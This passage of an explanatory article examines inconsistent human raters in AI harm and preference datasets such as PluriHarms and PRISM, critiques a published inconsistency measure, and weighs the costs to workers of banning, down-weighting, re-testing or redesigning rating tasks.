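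The 44 cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected only repeats with different scores. In some cases, the person may have scored both answers at the same time, because after the first turn of a conversation PRISM shows two answers from the same model together, and these can be identical. A large gap between the scores of two identical answers on one screen would suggest carelessness more than a change of mind.

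### Do inconsistent raters judge harm differently?

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to compare consistent and inconsistent raters in PluriHarms. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores, of the same size.

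A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole set of requests. On average, raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than raters above it did. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge requests more permissively, so their inconsistency does not cancel out as random error would. They report that, for 18.6 per cent of prompts, filtering out these raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

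The 18.6 per cent is probably too high. In the appendix's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from consistent ones changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11 per cent), and drawing only from inconsistent ones changed 11 (7 per cent). The published figure looks like the sum of these two percentages. The paper also doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the researchers removed half the raters at random, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

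The ratio itself can penalise a lenient rater who is perfectly consistent. Suppose two raters rank every request in the same order and score each one either 0 or 100. The strict rater gives 100 to 80 per cent of all requests and to 95 per cent of those in a serious theme. The lenient rater gives 100 to 20 per cent of all requests and to 40 per cent in the same theme. The variance of such scores is proportional to share × (1 − share), so the ratios are

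strict rater: (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.20) = 0.30

lenient rater: (0.40 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 1.50.

They differ only in where they draw the line, yet the lenient rater looks five times as inconsistent. Mild themes have the opposite effect, so the overall result depends on the mix of themes. But this could explain at least part of the 13-point difference. A developer who filtered raters by this ratio might therefore remove people for being lenient.

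Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their classifications are interpretations and that a single researcher decided which PluriHarms requests were equivalent. They trained no reward model, so it remains unknown whether filtering raters this way would improve one.

### Is it just inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that these raters weren't paying attention. They report that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content.

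The checks in PluriHarms rule out people who clicked at random throughout. Li and colleagues excluded 8 of 108 participants for failing at least one of three checks, each of which asked for a score within a given range, such as 40 to 60. A random clicker would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing all three. The remaining raters also gave three plainly harmful requests an average score of 92 and three plainly harmless ones an average of 7. But someone who answered a tenth of the items without reading them would still pass all three checks about 78 per cent of the time.

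Ghafouri and colleagues have a better argument from the equivalent pairs. One pair consisted of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and only 5 per cent of raters gave the two questions scores more than 30 points apart. The share was 22 per cent for two questions about finding weaknesses in software and 24 per cent for the reactor requests. Occasional random clicks alone should have produced no more large gaps in those pairs than in the Goldman Sachs pair.

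Random lapses therefore explain only a small part of the inconsistency on the harder pairs. Skimming could explain more, because a tired rater can understand a question about someone's degree at a glance but may miss a detail in a technical request. Some raters may also have seen a real difference between the reactor requests, since the average scores differed by 15 points. The data on the PRISM greetings don't show whether a rater had no opinion or wasn't reading.

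The researchers found that the inconsistency ratio varied smoothly across people, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio. Any cut-off between unreliable and acceptable raters is therefore a judgment call, and a strict one will exclude ordinary people.

### The case for keeping disagreement

Other researchers worry more that developers will discard real differences of opinion. *Diverging Preferences* traced disagreements to formatting, personal taste, the kind of user an answer suited, and when and how a chatbot should refuse. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) cite its finding that raters disagreed on over 30 per cent of examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. They separate errors, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click, from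 legitimate variation on subjective questions. They recommend publishing each rater's labels alongside any consensus label, which would also help analysts look for degenerate raters.

Li and colleagues tested whether individual differences in PluriHarms were stable enough to predict. They gave GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 requests and asked it to predict the rater's scores for the other 50. The average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when the model was given the group's average scores instead. If the differences between raters had been purely momentary, a rater's own scores should have helped much less. Ghafouri and colleagues' results come from the same dataset, so the same people can have stable tendencies and still give very different scores to individual requests.

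A rater can be predictable without being sincere. A rater who gave every request a 90 would be the easiest of all to predict. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Rating responses by their length also produces systematic variation, so a developer who keeps all systematic disagreement will keep raters who do this.

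Whether sincere disagreement is worth keeping also depends on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne argues that in some projects, developers use raters to apply the company's own standards to more cases. A rater who sincerely rejects those standards is unsuitable for such a project, and comparing the rater's choices with the company's own labels is a fair test. In other projects, developers want raters to represent the public, so they should expect disagreement and shouldn't exclude anyone for low agreement. Raters who ignore the answers aren't useful in either case.

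### Three raters with the same agreement score

Both approaches can fail when the data includes refusals. Suppose three raters each judge 200 pairs of answers. Half the pairs concern factual questions. In the other half, one answer is a refusal, which is usually shorter and which most raters prefer. The first rater shares the majority's taste on factual questions but dislikes refusals, the second flips a coin for each pair, and the third always picks the longer answer.

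| | Dislikes refusals | Flips coins | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority on factual questions | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Matches the majority on refusals | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Matches the majority overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Makes the same choice on a repeated pair | 68% | 50% | 100% |
| Prefers a long refusal to a short answer | 20% | 50% | 100% |

A developer who follows Ghafouri and colleagues in testing for consistency would rightly suspect the coin-flipper. But the rater who applies a length rule would look the most reliable of the three, and a strict cut-off would also exclude the person who dislikes refusals. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid judgement.

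A developer who keeps raters who disagree systematically would also drop the coin-flipper, whose choices follow no pattern. The other two raters disagree with the majority mainly about refusals, so this developer would keep both and mistake the length-rule rater for a second person who dislikes refusals.

Pairs with a long refusal and a short answer separate a rater who sincerely dislikes refusals from one who always picks the longer response. In ten such pairs, the sincere rater would choose the refusal about twice, and the other would choose it all ten times. The developer has to suspect that a rater is judging by length to think of this test, and most datasets will contain few such pairs unless someone adds them.

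### What a false accusation costs

Suppose a workforce of 1,000 has 50 degenerate raters, 150 sincere raters with a minority view and 800 who share the majority's view. A test flags 80 per cent of the degenerate raters, 20 per cent of the minority and 2 per cent of the majority. It therefore flags 86 people, of whom 46 are sincere.

If the developer bans all 86, the minority's share of sincere raters falls from 15.8 to 13.3 per cent, and the falsely accused lose their income. In the Communications Workers of America survey of US data workers, the median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 86 per cent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Banned raters can also lose work elsewhere if the ban lowers their approval rating, since studies such as Wu's accept only people with ratings of at least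 95 per cent. It is hard to challenge a ban when reviewers must not tell the rater what raised suspicion, as on some OpenAI projects.

Halving the flagged raters' weight in training does less harm. They keep their jobs, and the minority's share of the sincere raters' total weight falls only to 14.6 per cent. But the degenerate raters also keep half their influence. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest setting the weights by consistency, which would again favour the length-rule rater.

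Re-testing costs money but can clear a sincere rater. An extra 100 comparisons would cost $50 per suspect, or $4,300 for all 86, at the 50 cents per judgement that Ghafouri and colleagues use in an example. The developer should choose comparisons to fit the suspicion, using padded answers if the rater seems to choose by length, bad answers if the rater seems to approve everything, and repeated items if the rater seems to choose at random. For routine checks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. But 20 repeats can be too few to tell a careful rater from one who chooses at random, so a poor result should lead to a longer test rather than a ban.

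Researchers can change the task without accusing any rater. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving out greetings, offering an "unsure" option, allowing realistic time, and asking about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately. These changes help sincere raters who had no opinion or didn't know which standard to apply, but they won't stop someone determined to click through the work.

| Remedy | If the rater is sincere | If the rater is degenerate |
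|---|---|---|
| Ban | The worker loses income and the data loses a viewpoint | The bad labels stop |
| Half weight | The worker keeps the job but counts for less | Half the influence remains |
| Re-test | The worker does about $50 of paid work and can clear their name | Bad labels continue until the result |
| Change the task | No penalty, and often an easier job | Some shortcuts become less tempting, but others remain |

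A developer can restore a rater's weight or fix a badly designed task, but cannot easily restore the income a banned rater has lost. So it makes sense to change the task first, reduce a suspected rater's weight during a re-test, and ban only for failures that no taste could explain, such as repeatedly approving answers to the wrong question.
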